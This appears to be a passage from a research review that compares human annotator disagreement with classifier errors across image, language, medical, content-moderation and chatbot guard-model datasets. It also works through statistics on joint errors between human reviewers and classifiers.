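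The photographs made the task much harder for the models but not clearly harder for people. The best model accuracy fell from 91 percent with captions to 62 percent with photographs, and no model got more than 42 percent of the contradictions right with photographs. Some of the drop comes from a different mix of labels, since people judged more of the statements to be contradictions when they saw the photograph. But all 13 models also did worse on the statements that people judged neutral with the photograph than they had on the same statements with captions.

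A classifier's mistakes can correlate less with human disagreement because the classifier is bad at the task and gets many items wrong that people find easy. A human reviewer can catch these extra mistakes, but the classifier may still get disputed items wrong just as often, so the lower correlation doesn't make the two safer as a pair of checks. Riedler and colleagues found that the models were less accurate with photographs at every level of human agreement, so the lower correlation came with more mistakes on disputed statements too.

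### Polyps and clinical trials

In medical studies, the answer depends heavily on what people disagree about. In *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2020), three pathologists each classified 3,152 microscope images of colon growths as showing either a harmless polyp or one that can become cancerous. They split two to one on 40 percent of the images. The researchers then trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on the majority labels.

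On separate test images, the classifier's area under the curve (AUC) was 91 percent when all three pathologists had agreed and 66 percent when one had dissented. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random precancerous image above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The gap between the two groups of images is among the largest reported for any task in this section.

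Wrong labels could account for much of the gap. If pathologists err independently at the same rate, the majority in a two-to-one vote is wrong at that rate too. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2021) uses labels that seven pathologists later gave the same images. On average, a pathologist differed from the majority of the seven on 17 percent of images. If 17 percent of the two-to-one labels in each class were wrong, the AUC would fall from 91 to about 77 percent, which is about half of the drop, even if the images were no harder for the classifier. The true share of wrong labels may be higher, because pathologists tend to split two to one on the hardest images.

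The 2020 study also reports that the classifier's confidence correlates strongly with the pathologists' agreement, but it bases this on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is not a correlation. The gap of 0.30 means that at some confidence level, the share of images below that level was 30 percentage points higher for disputed images than for unanimous ones. The difference is real and fairly large, but it comes from harmless polyps in the training set, whose labels the classifier was trained on.

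A blinded test gives more convincing support. The pathologists looked again at 75 harmless polyps from the half on which the classifier was more confident and 75 from the other half. They split two to one on 13 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second. The researchers then used a second network to alter the 75 images from the confident half to make them harder to classify. The pathologists split on 17 of the altered images (23 percent), compared with 10 of the originals (13 percent). The increase could be chance, but altering the images directly tests whether people and classifiers struggle with the same features.

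Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, studied summaries of clinical trials in which crowdworkers had marked the words describing the participants, treatments and outcomes. The researchers needed a difficulty score for each sentence but had expert labels only for the test set. For the training set, they trained a model on nine tenths of the data, used it to mark the remaining tenth, and compared its marks with the crowdworkers'. They scored a sentence as more difficult the more the two sets of marks differed.

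This score, which compares the model with the workers, correlated only weakly with how far the workers agreed with each other (0.34 for participants, 0.30 for treatments and 0.31 for outcomes). Workers' mistakes raise the score as much as the model's do, so it isn't a pure measure of classifier difficulty. But it had some validity, since test-set scores calculated this way correlated at between 0.57 and 0.71 with scores that used the experts' labels.

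The relationship is weak partly because workers can all miss the same technical term and so agree with each other. The model marked words in many sentences where no worker had marked any. These sentences get the maximum difficulty score, although the workers were unanimous. When the researchers inspected them, they found that some were truly difficult and others were mistakes by the model. In the difficult ones, at least some of the model's marks will have been right, so a classifier trained on the workers' labels could find words that every worker on that sentence had missed. It had presumably learned the terms, or the kinds of sentence they appear in, from other workers who recognized them.

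The workers' agreement was also a poor guide to which sentences help in training. When Yang and colleagues weighted sentences by predicted agreement, the model's F1 score rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 to 4.8 points when they weighted by predicted difficulty.

### What separates high-overlap tasks from low-overlap ones

Two of the studies used almost the same measure, the rank correlation between the average predictive entropy of several models and the entropy of the human votes. This makes five of the datasets easier to compare.

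| Dataset | Votes per item | Models | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces (FER+) | up to 10 | 8 vision models | 0.57 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 8 vision models | 0.36 |
| Inference from captions (SNLI) | 100 | small / larger language models | 0.39 / 0.28 |
| Sentiment (DynaSent) | 5 | small / larger language models | 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Inference from varied texts (MNLI) | 100 | small / larger language models | −0.01 / 0.13 |

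The number of votes can't be the main reason the correlations differ. Having few votes makes the measure of disagreement less precise, but MNLI has 100 per item and some of the lowest correlations. The SNLI and MNLI results also come from the same models, measures and rule for choosing disputed pairs, so something about the texts must matter. SNLI is about photographs of everyday scenes, whereas MNLI covers letters, stories and conversations, where the answer depends more on what a speaker meant.

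A plausible explanation is that overlap is high when people disagree because the item contains weak evidence, and low when they disagree about how to interpret clear evidence or because they lack knowledge. Polyps fit the first case well. Wei and colleagues note that tissue changes gradually from normal to precancerous, so an image with only slight signs of the change is hard for both people and classifiers to give one of two labels. Clinical trials fit the second case, because a technical term that a worker doesn't know may be common in the training data.

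The faces fit the explanation less well. Singh and Pakrashi say emotion is subjective and varies by culture, yet faces have the highest correlation in the table. The images may be so small that much of the disagreement comes from weak evidence after all, or training on majority labels may have mattered as much as Singh and Pakrashi suggest. The explanation is only a guess, since there are just five datasets and they differ in many other ways.

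The correlation also depends on the models' accuracy. It can be lower when models make mistakes on all kinds of items, as Riedler and colleagues' did with photographs, because annotators don't share most of those difficulties, or when models make almost no mistakes, as with CIFAR-10H, because there is little to compare. A correlation measured with one generation of classifiers may therefore not hold for the next, even with the same items and annotators.

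If the explanation is right, content moderation should be a mixed case. A linguist attributed about two thirds of the closest splits over whether tweets were offensive to subjectivity, which would favor low overlap between annotator disagreement and model uncertainty. The linguist attributed another third to ambiguous wording or missing context, which would favor high overlap.

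## Evidence from offensive and harmful content

People disagree about offensive posts partly because the text is unclear but mostly because their standards differ, so one would expect a moderate overlap between the posts that are hard for annotators and those that are hard for classifiers. Studies of toxic posts have found roughly this, although most of their reference labels come from only two to five votes each.

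### Confidence and agreement on toxic posts

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, repeated the data-map comparison on three sets of social media posts. They trained RoBERTa-base on one label per post for five epochs and averaged the probability it gave to that label. They then compared this confidence with the share of annotators who chose the majority label.

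| Dataset | Posts | Votes per post | Linear correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree* (offensive or not) | 10,440 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (did the author intend to offend?) | 45,318 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (hateful, neutral or supportive) | 39,565 | 2.3 | 0.45 |

In all three datasets, the classifier was less confident on posts that annotators disagreed about, though it was never given the vote shares. Agreement accounts for 14 to 20 percent of the variation in confidence. The true relationship may be stronger, because the posts have so few votes that the measure of agreement is crude (a post with a single vote counts as full agreement).

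Leonardelli and colleagues oversampled tweets that had divided their five classifiers, which provides a second piece of evidence. Among the tweets they labeled, 28 percent split the annotators 3–2, compared with an estimated 12 percent of the whole pool. A gap this large is possible only if tweets that divide classifiers are also more likely to divide people. The oversampling probably also makes the correlation of 0.44 higher than it would be among unselected tweets, because agreement varies more in the selected set.

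Like any data map, these results describe posts the classifier trained on, not new ones.

### Mistakes on contested hate speech

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured accuracy on held-out posts instead. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Workers disagreed on about half of the posts. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, one on the majority label, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output (a "head") for each of 106 annotators. The third version's predictions came from averaging the heads' probabilities.

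| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, contested posts | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 |
| One head per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 |

With majority labels, the error rate was 20 percent on posts that annotators agreed on and 42 percent on contested ones, and the contested half accounted for about two thirds of the errors. Soft labels did not change the gap.

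These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people and the classifier err on the same posts. If a dissenting vote counts as a human error, a randomly chosen worker errs on 16.5 percent of posts, all of them contested. The classifier errs on 30.9 percent of all posts but on 42.1 percent of the contested ones. Both therefore err on 6.9 percent of posts, which is 36 percent more than the 5.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. With one head per annotator, the increase is 45 percent. This calculation ignores differences in difficulty among contested posts, and it treats all unanimous posts as easy for people, which three votes can't establish.

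It also isn't a rate of joint misses, because many of the errors don't let harmful posts through. On 405 of the 950 contested test posts, workers chose only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The classifier trained on majority labels got about 164 of those wrong, or 41 percent of its errors on contested posts. If it confused the two harmful labels, the error would make no difference to a platform that removes both, but would matter a great deal to one that removes hate speech and allows offensive language.

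Part of the gap in the classifier's accuracy between agreed and contested posts may come from the mix of labels rather than from disagreement. Posts with the majority label "offensive" make up 18 percent of the agreed posts and 39 percent of the contested ones. Among contested posts, the classifier was right on 74 percent of those labeled hate speech but only 45 percent of those labeled offensive. The mix of labels would explain part of the gap if the classifier also struggles with offensive posts when annotators agree.

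Contested posts also have less reliable reference labels. The classifier's prediction matched a dissenting worker on 29 percent of them, which accounts for about 69 percent of its errors there. A classifier that chose at random between the two wrong labels would match the dissenter in half of its errors. Many of the predictions counted as errors therefore agreed with one of the three workers, and might have matched the majority if different workers had labeled the post.

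HateXplain workers who disagreed over whether a post was "hate speech" or "offensive" were apparently reacting to the same words and drawing the line in different places. Workers were asked to highlight the words that justified their labels. For posts that had split between these two labels, Muhumuza and colleagues took pairs of workers and divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

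If so, such posts may not lower the classifier's confidence, since the evidence in the text is clear. The version trained on majority labels assigned an average probability of 0.71 to its wrong answers on these posts.

The study is a workshop paper that uses one dataset and one model family, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It reports a test set of 1,892 posts, but the label counts add up to 1,924, which also fits the reported overall accuracy better. It also reports that about 70 percent of predictions on contested posts match the majority, which can't be right if accuracy on those posts is at most 58 percent. The doubling of the error rate is too large for mistakes of this size to explain, but smaller differences between the three versions are less reliable.

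### Learning each annotator's votes

Training a separate head for each annotator widened the gap in accuracy. It also lowered the average probability of the wrong answers on posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive" from 0.71 to 0.50, while soft labels lowered it to 0.65. Anand and colleagues seem to report instead that learning individual votes makes a model more confident on hard posts.

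The DisCo model receives a post and an annotator's identity and predicts that annotator's label, so it has a separate confidence value for each vote. These values still correlated with annotator agreement, at 0.46 for the tweets, 0.44 for the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 0.51 for Measuring Hate Speech, so contested posts remained harder even when the model was given the annotator's identity. In each dataset, its confidence was also much higher for majority votes than for dissenting ones.

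The pattern reversed on posts where the ordinary classifier had given the reference label a probability below 0.5, with DisCo more confident in the dissenting votes. Part of this reversal comes from how the researchers selected the posts. With two labels, a probability below 0.5 for the majority's label means one above 0.5 for the dissenters' label. If DisCo makes similar predictions from the text, it will also tend to favor the dissenters' label on these posts.

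Still, some of the dissenters were probably right. When Anand and colleagues read posts where DisCo strongly supported a dissenting vote and the ordinary classifier doubted the majority, they judged that the majority label was usually wrong. One post from Measuring Hate Speech combined a homophobic slur with a wish that the target "burn in hell", yet its reference label was "supportive". (In that dataset, the reference label comes from a statistical score based on ten questions, so the annotators may not be to blame.)

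The results of the two studies are compatible because the studies measure different things. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators call any post with a certain slur hate speech, while the other 40 call it offensive. Three of the 100 label one such post, and two of them are among the 40, so the reference label is "offensive". A model that has learned every annotator's habits predicts all three votes correctly and with high confidence, including the dissenting one. But averaging its predictions for all 100 annotators gives "hate speech" with a probability of 0.6, which counts as an error. The same model can therefore be very confident in its correct predictions of individual votes and only moderately confident in its wrong prediction of the majority label.

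That doesn't account for all of the lost accuracy. On contested posts with the majority label "offensive", accuracy fell from 45 to 25 percent. The published figures imply that accuracy rose from about 57 to 71 percent on contested posts labeled "normal", so the averaged model seems to have chosen "offensive" less often.

Another likely cause is a shortage of labels per annotator. The HateXplain model included anyone who had labeled at least 50 training posts. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used the Gab Hate Corpus, which has far more labels per annotator. The corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, and its 18 annotators labeled an average of about 4,800 posts each. A BERT model with one head per annotator predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared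 with 57.3.

They also tried the method on Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labeled for six emotions. The model with separate heads did worse than the ordinary one on four of the six. After they removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels each, the model with separate heads did better on four, although the differences were within the variation between training runs. DisCo had similar trouble with Measuring Hate Speech, where annotators labeled only 17 posts each on average. It confidently learned more than one label for only about 12 percent of the contested posts.

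### Predicting which posts will divide people

A model with separate heads can also estimate how much people would disagree about a new post. If some heads classify it as hateful and others don't, the annotators whose labels they learned to predict might split too. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured this predicted disagreement by multiplying the share of heads that classified the post as hateful by the share that didn't. The result is 0 when all the heads give the same label and 0.25 when they split evenly.

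On the Gab posts, this measure followed real disagreement more closely than did an ordinary classifier's output probability or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. But separate heads may not be necessary. A model trained to predict the disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47 between its predictions and the real disagreement.

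Predicted disagreement also helped identify mistakes. It averaged 0.049 when the majority of the heads was right and 0.170 when the majority was wrong. With 18 heads, that is roughly the difference between one head disagreeing with the rest and four heads doing so.

That average combines false alarms with missed hate speech, and only the misses can become joint misses. The model was almost always uncertain on false alarms, where predicted disagreement averaged 0.199. The average was 0.141 on hateful posts that the model missed, almost the same as on those it caught (0.140). The values for missed posts also fell into two clusters, one with low predicted disagreement. The model missed about 40 percent of the hateful posts, so its confident misses matter for a system that sends only uncertain posts to reviewers.

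Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, tested a similar idea on news comments with at least ten annotators each. They used conformal prediction with a 90 percent coverage guarantee to predict a set of labels for each comment, and trained a second output to predict a range for how divided the annotators were. A comment goes to a moderator if its predicted set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the upper end of its disagreement range exceeds a threshold.

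For a classifier without the disagreement output, being flagged as uncertain correlated only weakly with annotator disagreement (0.24 to 0.28, depending on the conformal method). Training the classifier to predict disagreement as well barely changed this, but flags from the disagreement output correlated better, at up to 0.47. That result is better than it looks, because a yes-or-no flag can't correlate perfectly with a graded score. If the scores follow a bell curve, even a perfect split at the median reaches only 0.80.

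The system still wasn't very selective. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 85 percent of the contested comments, the better versions also flagged between 55 and 66 percent of the comments that people mostly agree about, which moderators would have to read as well.

### What reviewers can add

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending a post to human moderators if annotators would probably disagree about it. That reduces errors only if the moderators are more likely than the classifier to judge the post correctly, and people are least reliable on these posts.

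In the study by Villate-Castillo and colleagues, the classifier mislabeled 35 to 42 percent of the comments it flagged as uncertain, so more than half of the flagged comments were already labeled correctly. Flagging also misses some errors. A 90 percent guarantee allows the set of labels to omit the reference label for one comment in ten. Because this classifier was less than 90 percent accurate, the set always contains at least one label. When the set omits the right label, it therefore contains only the wrong one, and the comment is not flagged as uncertain.

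The table shows what this means for 1,000 comments. Suppose the classifier flags 300, is wrong about 40 percent of those, and is also wrong about 100 of the 700 it doesn't flag. The number of flagged comments is invented, but the rest is close to the study's results. The reviewer's decision on a flagged comment is final.

| Who decides flagged comments | Error rate on flagged comments | Errors, flagged | Errors, not flagged | Total errors |
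| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 40% | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Reviewer | 5% | 15 | 100 | 115 |
| Reviewer | 20% | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Reviewer | 30% | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Reviewer | 40% | 120 | 100 | 220 |

Reviewers who rarely err on the 300 flagged comments cut the total of 220 errors almost in half. Reviewers who err 30 percent of the time remove only 30 errors after reading the same 300 comments. Reviewers who err as often as the classifier on these comments change which ones are mislabeled but not how many.

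The votes in the dataset give some idea of which row is realistic. On most comments, between 20 and 40 percent of annotators voted against the majority. A single reviewer who judged comments the way those annotators did would disagree with the reference label just as often. If three such reviewers each had a 30 percent chance of disagreeing with the label, their majority would disagree with it 22 percent of the time, which leaves 165 errors in total. Professional moderators may do better still because they know the platform's policy and can look up the context, but the study included no reviewers, so it didn't measure how much better.

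Reviewers can help most when the classifier is unsure but people would agree. Every annotator labeled one post in the Gab data, "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", as hate speech, but only 44 percent of the model's heads classified it that way, so the model as a whole did not flag it. A reviewer would almost certainly catch it. The system of Villate-Castillo and colleagues already estimates both classifier uncertainty and annotator disagreement, but it sends a comment to a reviewer if either is high. To remove the most errors with limited staff, it would make more sense to prioritize comments with high classifier uncertainty and low predicted disagreement.

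There can still be good reasons to show people the contested comments. Villate-Castillo and colleagues argue that people who understand the policy and its context should make the final judgment. In that case, the reviewer decides how the policy applies to the comment, and a second opinion or a clearer rule may help more than one person's quick decision. Counting the reviewer's decision as a correction of the classifier's mistake would overstate how much protection the two checks provide.

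### Guard models for chatbots

For chatbots, the corresponding test would compare a guard model's error rate on prompts and responses that annotators agreed about with its error rate on those they disagreed about. Two 2026 papers on guard models don't include that comparison in their main results.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model trained on data from WildGuard, a collection of prompts and responses labeled for harm. They compare it with larger guards on nine benchmarks, including BeaverTails and WildGuard's own test set. Following what they describe as the standard protocol, they report one F1 score per benchmark, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. One of the larger guards, Qwen3Guard, can also answer "controversial" when the verdict depends on the policy. The protocol converts these answers to "safe" or "unsafe" before scoring,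 which removes information that could be compared with annotator disagreement.

A single score also can't show whether different guards fail on the same items. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that six guards scored between 87.8 and 89.2 on WildGuard's prompts, but they could have missed the same contested prompts or different ones.

He and colleagues do publish detailed data on agreement. They built JudiAct, a guard that looks at images as well as text and chooses among four actions: "allow", "warn", "review" and "refuse". For example, if someone asks for the elevator and their photo shows a fire, the right action is "warn". If they ask whether to use an extinguisher whose label is illegible, the right action is "review", because someone has to check the label first.

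Two annotators independently chose an action for each of 27,819 requests and answers, and they agreed 85.5 percent of the time. They differed mostly over how much caution was necessary. The most common disagreement, with 1,468 cases, was between "allow" and "warn". One annotator chose "allow" and the other "refuse" in only 82 cases, or 0.3 percent.

The counts can also be used to compare people with the guard, at least by action. Treating one annotator's choices as predictions and the other's as reference labels gives an F1 score for each action, which can be compared with JudiAct's score.

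| Action | One annotator against the other | JudiAct, requests | JudiAct, answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 93 | 83 | 90 |
| Refuse | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Review | 75 | 61 | 46 |
| Warn | 67 | 76 | 68 |

Both the annotators and the guard did better on "allow" and "refuse" than on the two actions in between, but the annotators had the most trouble with "warn", whereas the guard did worst on "review". This suggests a partial overlap, though the comparison is loose. The human scores cover the training data as well as the test data. JudiAct's scores use final labels, which the researchers settled through a further vote when the annotators had disagreed. "Review" is also rare among the test answers (132 of 2,903), which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. Most importantly, the annotators and the guard can have trouble with the same action without getting the same items wrong.

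In a separate check in the same project, a language model also chose an action for each item. It differed from the two annotators on 932 of the 23,787 items where they had agreed, or 4 percent. Such a low rate is what one would expect if items that are clear to people are also clear to the model, but it could also occur if people and the model share some mistakes. He and colleagues had other people recheck the 932 items, but items on which both annotators and the model had made the same mistake would have gone straight into the training data.

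Testing whether guard models fail on contested items requires datasets that keep the individual votes. Oesterling and colleagues note that BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, the full WildGuard dataset, provide only binary labels without detailed guidelines. Some labels don't come from human votes at all. For example, Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the types of harm in their training data.

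DICES is much better suited to the test, because 123 people rated each of its 350 conversations. With that many ratings, the share who call a conversation unsafe is accurate to within about 9 percentage points. Even 350 conversations would be enough to detect a large effect. If a guard model misclassified 10 percent of the less contested half and 20 percent of the more contested half, the difference would be about 2.6 times its standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance.

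The raters who judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply would complicate the result, because their votes make some safe replies look contested. Oesterling and colleagues offer a way to find such raters by fitting a simple model to each person's labels, using a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, that might make a text unsafe. Each model starts from "safe" and changes its answer only if the text contains concepts that the rater seems to object to. Such models predicted the safety labels of language models with more than 80 percent accuracy. Comparing a guard model's errors with rater disagreement before and after removing raters who misread the task would show how much of the apparent overlap between errors and disagreement comes from those raters.

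## Testing people and classifiers against an independent answer

Most of the studies so far use the same few votes both to sort items into agreed and contested and to supply the reference labels used to score the classifier. This double use can produce a gap in accuracy between the two groups even when no item is harder than any other.

### A gap that comes from sampling votes

Suppose there are two labels, and for each post 70 percent of people would choose the same one. A classifier always gives the label that most people would choose. Three people drawn at random vote on each post.

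All three annotators choose the population's majority label with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and the other label with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. The classifier therefore matches the vote on $0.343/0.370 = 92.7$ percent of unanimous posts. The vote is 2–1 for the population's majority label with probability $3(0.7)^2(0.3) = 0.441$ and 2–1 against it with probability $3(0.7)(0.3)^2 = 0.189$, so the classifier matches the vote on $0.441/0.630 = 70$ percent of these posts.

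The gap is 23 points, even though every post divides people to the same degree and the classifier treats all posts alike. It arises because a 2–1 vote is more likely than a 3–0 vote to produce the label that most people would reject.

On HateXplain, the gap between agreed and contested posts was 22 points for the classifier trained on majority labels. The two-label example only illustrates how such a gap can arise, since HateXplain has three labels and its posts surely differ in how much they divide people. If the other 30 percent of people in the example split evenly between two further labels, the gap is 19 points. With two labels and a classifier that predicts the population's majority label for only 90 percent of posts, the gap is 18 points. Some of the HateXplain gap is probably an artifact of this kind, but the published averages don't show how much.

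Collecting five votes per post doesn't remove the problem. The classifier in the example would match the majority label on 98.6 percent of posts with 5–0 votes, 92.7 percent with 4–1 votes and 70 percent with 3–2 votes. With 100 votes per post, the problem nearly disappears because the wrong label almost never wins.

An easier remedy is to estimate disagreement from some votes and score the classifier against others. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) does this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups. In the example, a fourth voter agrees with the classifier 70 percent of the time whether or not the first three were unanimous, so the gap disappears. A gap that remains under this test reflects a real difference between the items.

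### How few votes can hide a relationship

Having few votes per item can also make an overlap look too small. A disagreement score based on three votes is partly chance, which increases the variance of the scores but not their covariance with anything else, so the correlation shrinks.

How much it shrinks depends on each score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between items. If the chance errors in the two scores are independent, then

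$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.67 between scores with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 appears as $0.67\sqrt{0.45} = 0.45$.

The reliability of disagreement may be lower than 0.5. Suppose the share of people who would call a post offensive is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across posts. The table gives the reliability of the minority share in that case. The last column shows the correlation that would be observed if the true correlation were 0.67 and the classifier's score had a reliability of 0.9.

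| Votes per post | Reliability of minority share | Observed correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

These figures are only a guide, because real posts won't be spread so evenly. They suggest that noise accounts for only part of the weak results on datasets with few votes. Without that noise, the correlation of 0.13 for DynaSent, which has five votes per sentence, would rise only to about 0.23. Noise can't explain the near-zero correlations on MNLI, where each item has 100 votes. It also can't explain the moderate correlations that Lalor and colleagues found between people and networks, because the two halves of their human data correlated at 0.99.

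The formula doesn't apply when both scores are computed from the same votes, as when Anand and colleagues compared annotator agreement with the classifier's confidence in the annotators' majority label. Noise lowers such a correlation, while the sampling artifact raises it. Predictive uncertainty doesn't use a reference label, so only the noise affects its correlation with agreement.

Entropy estimated from few votes is also too low on average. If 70 percent of people would choose one of two labels, the true entropy is 0.88 bits. Three votes give 0 bits when they are unanimous and 0.92 bits when they split, for an average of 0.58. For $n$ votes and $K$ labels that people use, the shortfall is roughly $(K-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits. Inoshita puts it on the order of 1 bit for three votes and five to ten labels. The shortfall is larger for items that attract many different labels, so it makes clear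 and divided items look more alike and can change a correlation, which a constant shortfall wouldn't do.

The bias also affects estimates of how well any classifier could do. If the reference label is one random annotator's vote, the best possible classifier is wrong 30 percent of the time on items where 70 percent of annotators agree. Inoshita estimated this minimum error rate for GoEmotions, a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimate ranged from 26 to 39 percent, depending on the method. Some estimates exceeded the error rate of an existing classifier, which is impossible for a true minimum. The only claim that passed all the checks was that at least about a third of that classifier's error is unavoidable.

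"Unavoidable" here means that nobody could predict those votes from the text. The classifier might still have given the right answer, but checking that would require an answer that doesn't come from the votes.

### Counting shared errors

With an independent answer, researchers can count the inputs that both the person and the classifier get wrong. In the earlier example, where both struggle with the same tenth of harmful inputs, the counts would look like this.

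| | Classifier misses | Classifier catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person misses** | 2.12% | 2.88% |
| **Person catches** | 7.88% | 87.12% |

The joint miss rate is in the top left cell, so nobody has to infer it from a correlation.

To compare pairs with different error rates, researchers often use error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with image classifiers. It measures how often two judges are both right or both wrong, beyond what chance would produce:

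$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the table, the person and the classifier are both right or both wrong on $87.12 + 2.12 = 89.24$ percent of inputs. If their errors were independent, the figure would be $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86$ percent. Error consistency is therefore $(0.8924 - 0.86)/0.14 = 0.23$.

A value of 0.23 sounds low on a scale that ends at 1, yet joint misses are more than four times as common as under independence. Part of the reason is that 1 is out of reach here. Even if the classifier missed everything the person missed, the different error rates would limit $\kappa$ to 0.64. Given the two error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, one can convert $\kappa$ back into the rate of joint errors:

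$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}(e_1 + e_2 - 2e_1e_2).$$

$\kappa$ is a poor measure of how well one judge protects against the other's errors unless their error rates are also known. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that if one judge makes no errors, $\kappa$ is 0 however many the other makes. When the two error rates are equal, a $\kappa$ of 0.3 is what one would see if the second judge copied the first on 30 percent of items and answered independently on the rest.

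They recommend at least 1,000 items per judge and an accuracy of around 75 percent, with a limit of 90 percent, because the measure becomes unstable when errors are rare. Good safety checks may well be more than 90 percent accurate. In the example, a test with 1,000 harmful inputs would find about 21 joint misses, compared with 5 if the misses were independent. With 100 inputs, it would find about 2, compared with 0.5, and chance could easily produce that difference.

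Even a few errors in the independent answer can make a person and a classifier seem to share many more errors than they do. Suppose that they err independently, at rates of 5 and 10 percent, and that 2 percent of the answers are wrong. If there are only two possible labels, an item that both label correctly is counted as a joint error whenever the answer is wrong. The apparent rate of joint errors rises from 0.5 percent to $0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 85.5 = 2.2$ percent, about the same as in the example where a tenth of the items are hard for both. So someone should recheck the items that both got "wrong" before concluding that their errors overlap.

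### People and image classifiers

Image recognition is the best-studied case because researchers can distort a photograph of a known object and still know the right answer without relying on a vote among the people they test.

In the data that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2020, ten people saw each distorted image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". One set of images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these images, the average error consistency between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system.

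The next table uses these values to calculate how often two judges would both be wrong if each erred on 5 percent of items. The calculation is hypothetical because the images were much harder than a 5 percent error rate implies, and the values may not hold for easier images.

| Pair | Error consistency | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judges | 0 | 0.25% |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 0.57% |
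| Two people | 0.331 | 1.82% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 | 3.63% |

On these figures, a person and a network would make less than a third as many joint errors as two people, and less than a sixth as many as two networks. A second network would be the worst second check, even if its design were very different.

Some of the contrast comes from differences in accuracy. On silhouettes, for instance, people were right 75 percent of the time and the networks 54 percent, which alone limits $\kappa$ to 0.56. Klein and colleagues point out that people tend to be similar to each other in accuracy, so $\kappa$ between them should be higher anyway. They calculated confidence intervals for a larger version of the experiment and still found that people agree more with each other about which images are hard than with any model. But the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped, so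 small differences in the ranking mean little.

That larger experiment, reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of distorted images. On five sets, including sketches and blurred images, people were still more robust than the models, and the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other 12, the best models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

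How closely two networks' errors matched depended heavily on their training data. On sketches, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with a network of a different design trained on the same images, but only 0.44 with a copy of itself trained on images in altered styles. On images reduced to their edges, the values were 0.68 and 0.10. On silhouettes, the difference almost disappeared (0.71 and 0.67).

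The averages from 2021 may understate how often people and models would fail together in a mixed stream of images. Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency separately for each level of distortion and then averaged the results, which leaves out any overlap that arises because heavy distortion is hard for both people and models. Suppose that half the images are lightly distorted and a person and a model each err on 5 percent of them, while the other half are heavily distorted and each errs on 50 percent. If their errors are independent within each half, the averaged consistency is 0. For the whole stream it is 0.25, and both are wrong on 12.6 percent of images instead of the 7.6 percent that independence would predict. Removing the effect of distortion makes sense for studying how people and networks see, but it also removes some of the overlap that matters for predicting joint errors.

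*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same data by how hard each distortion was for people. With moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same images, often with the same wrong answer. With severe distortion, failures depended more on the person. When people could do no better than guess, their errors largely stopped matching, so overlap doesn't simply increase with difficulty.

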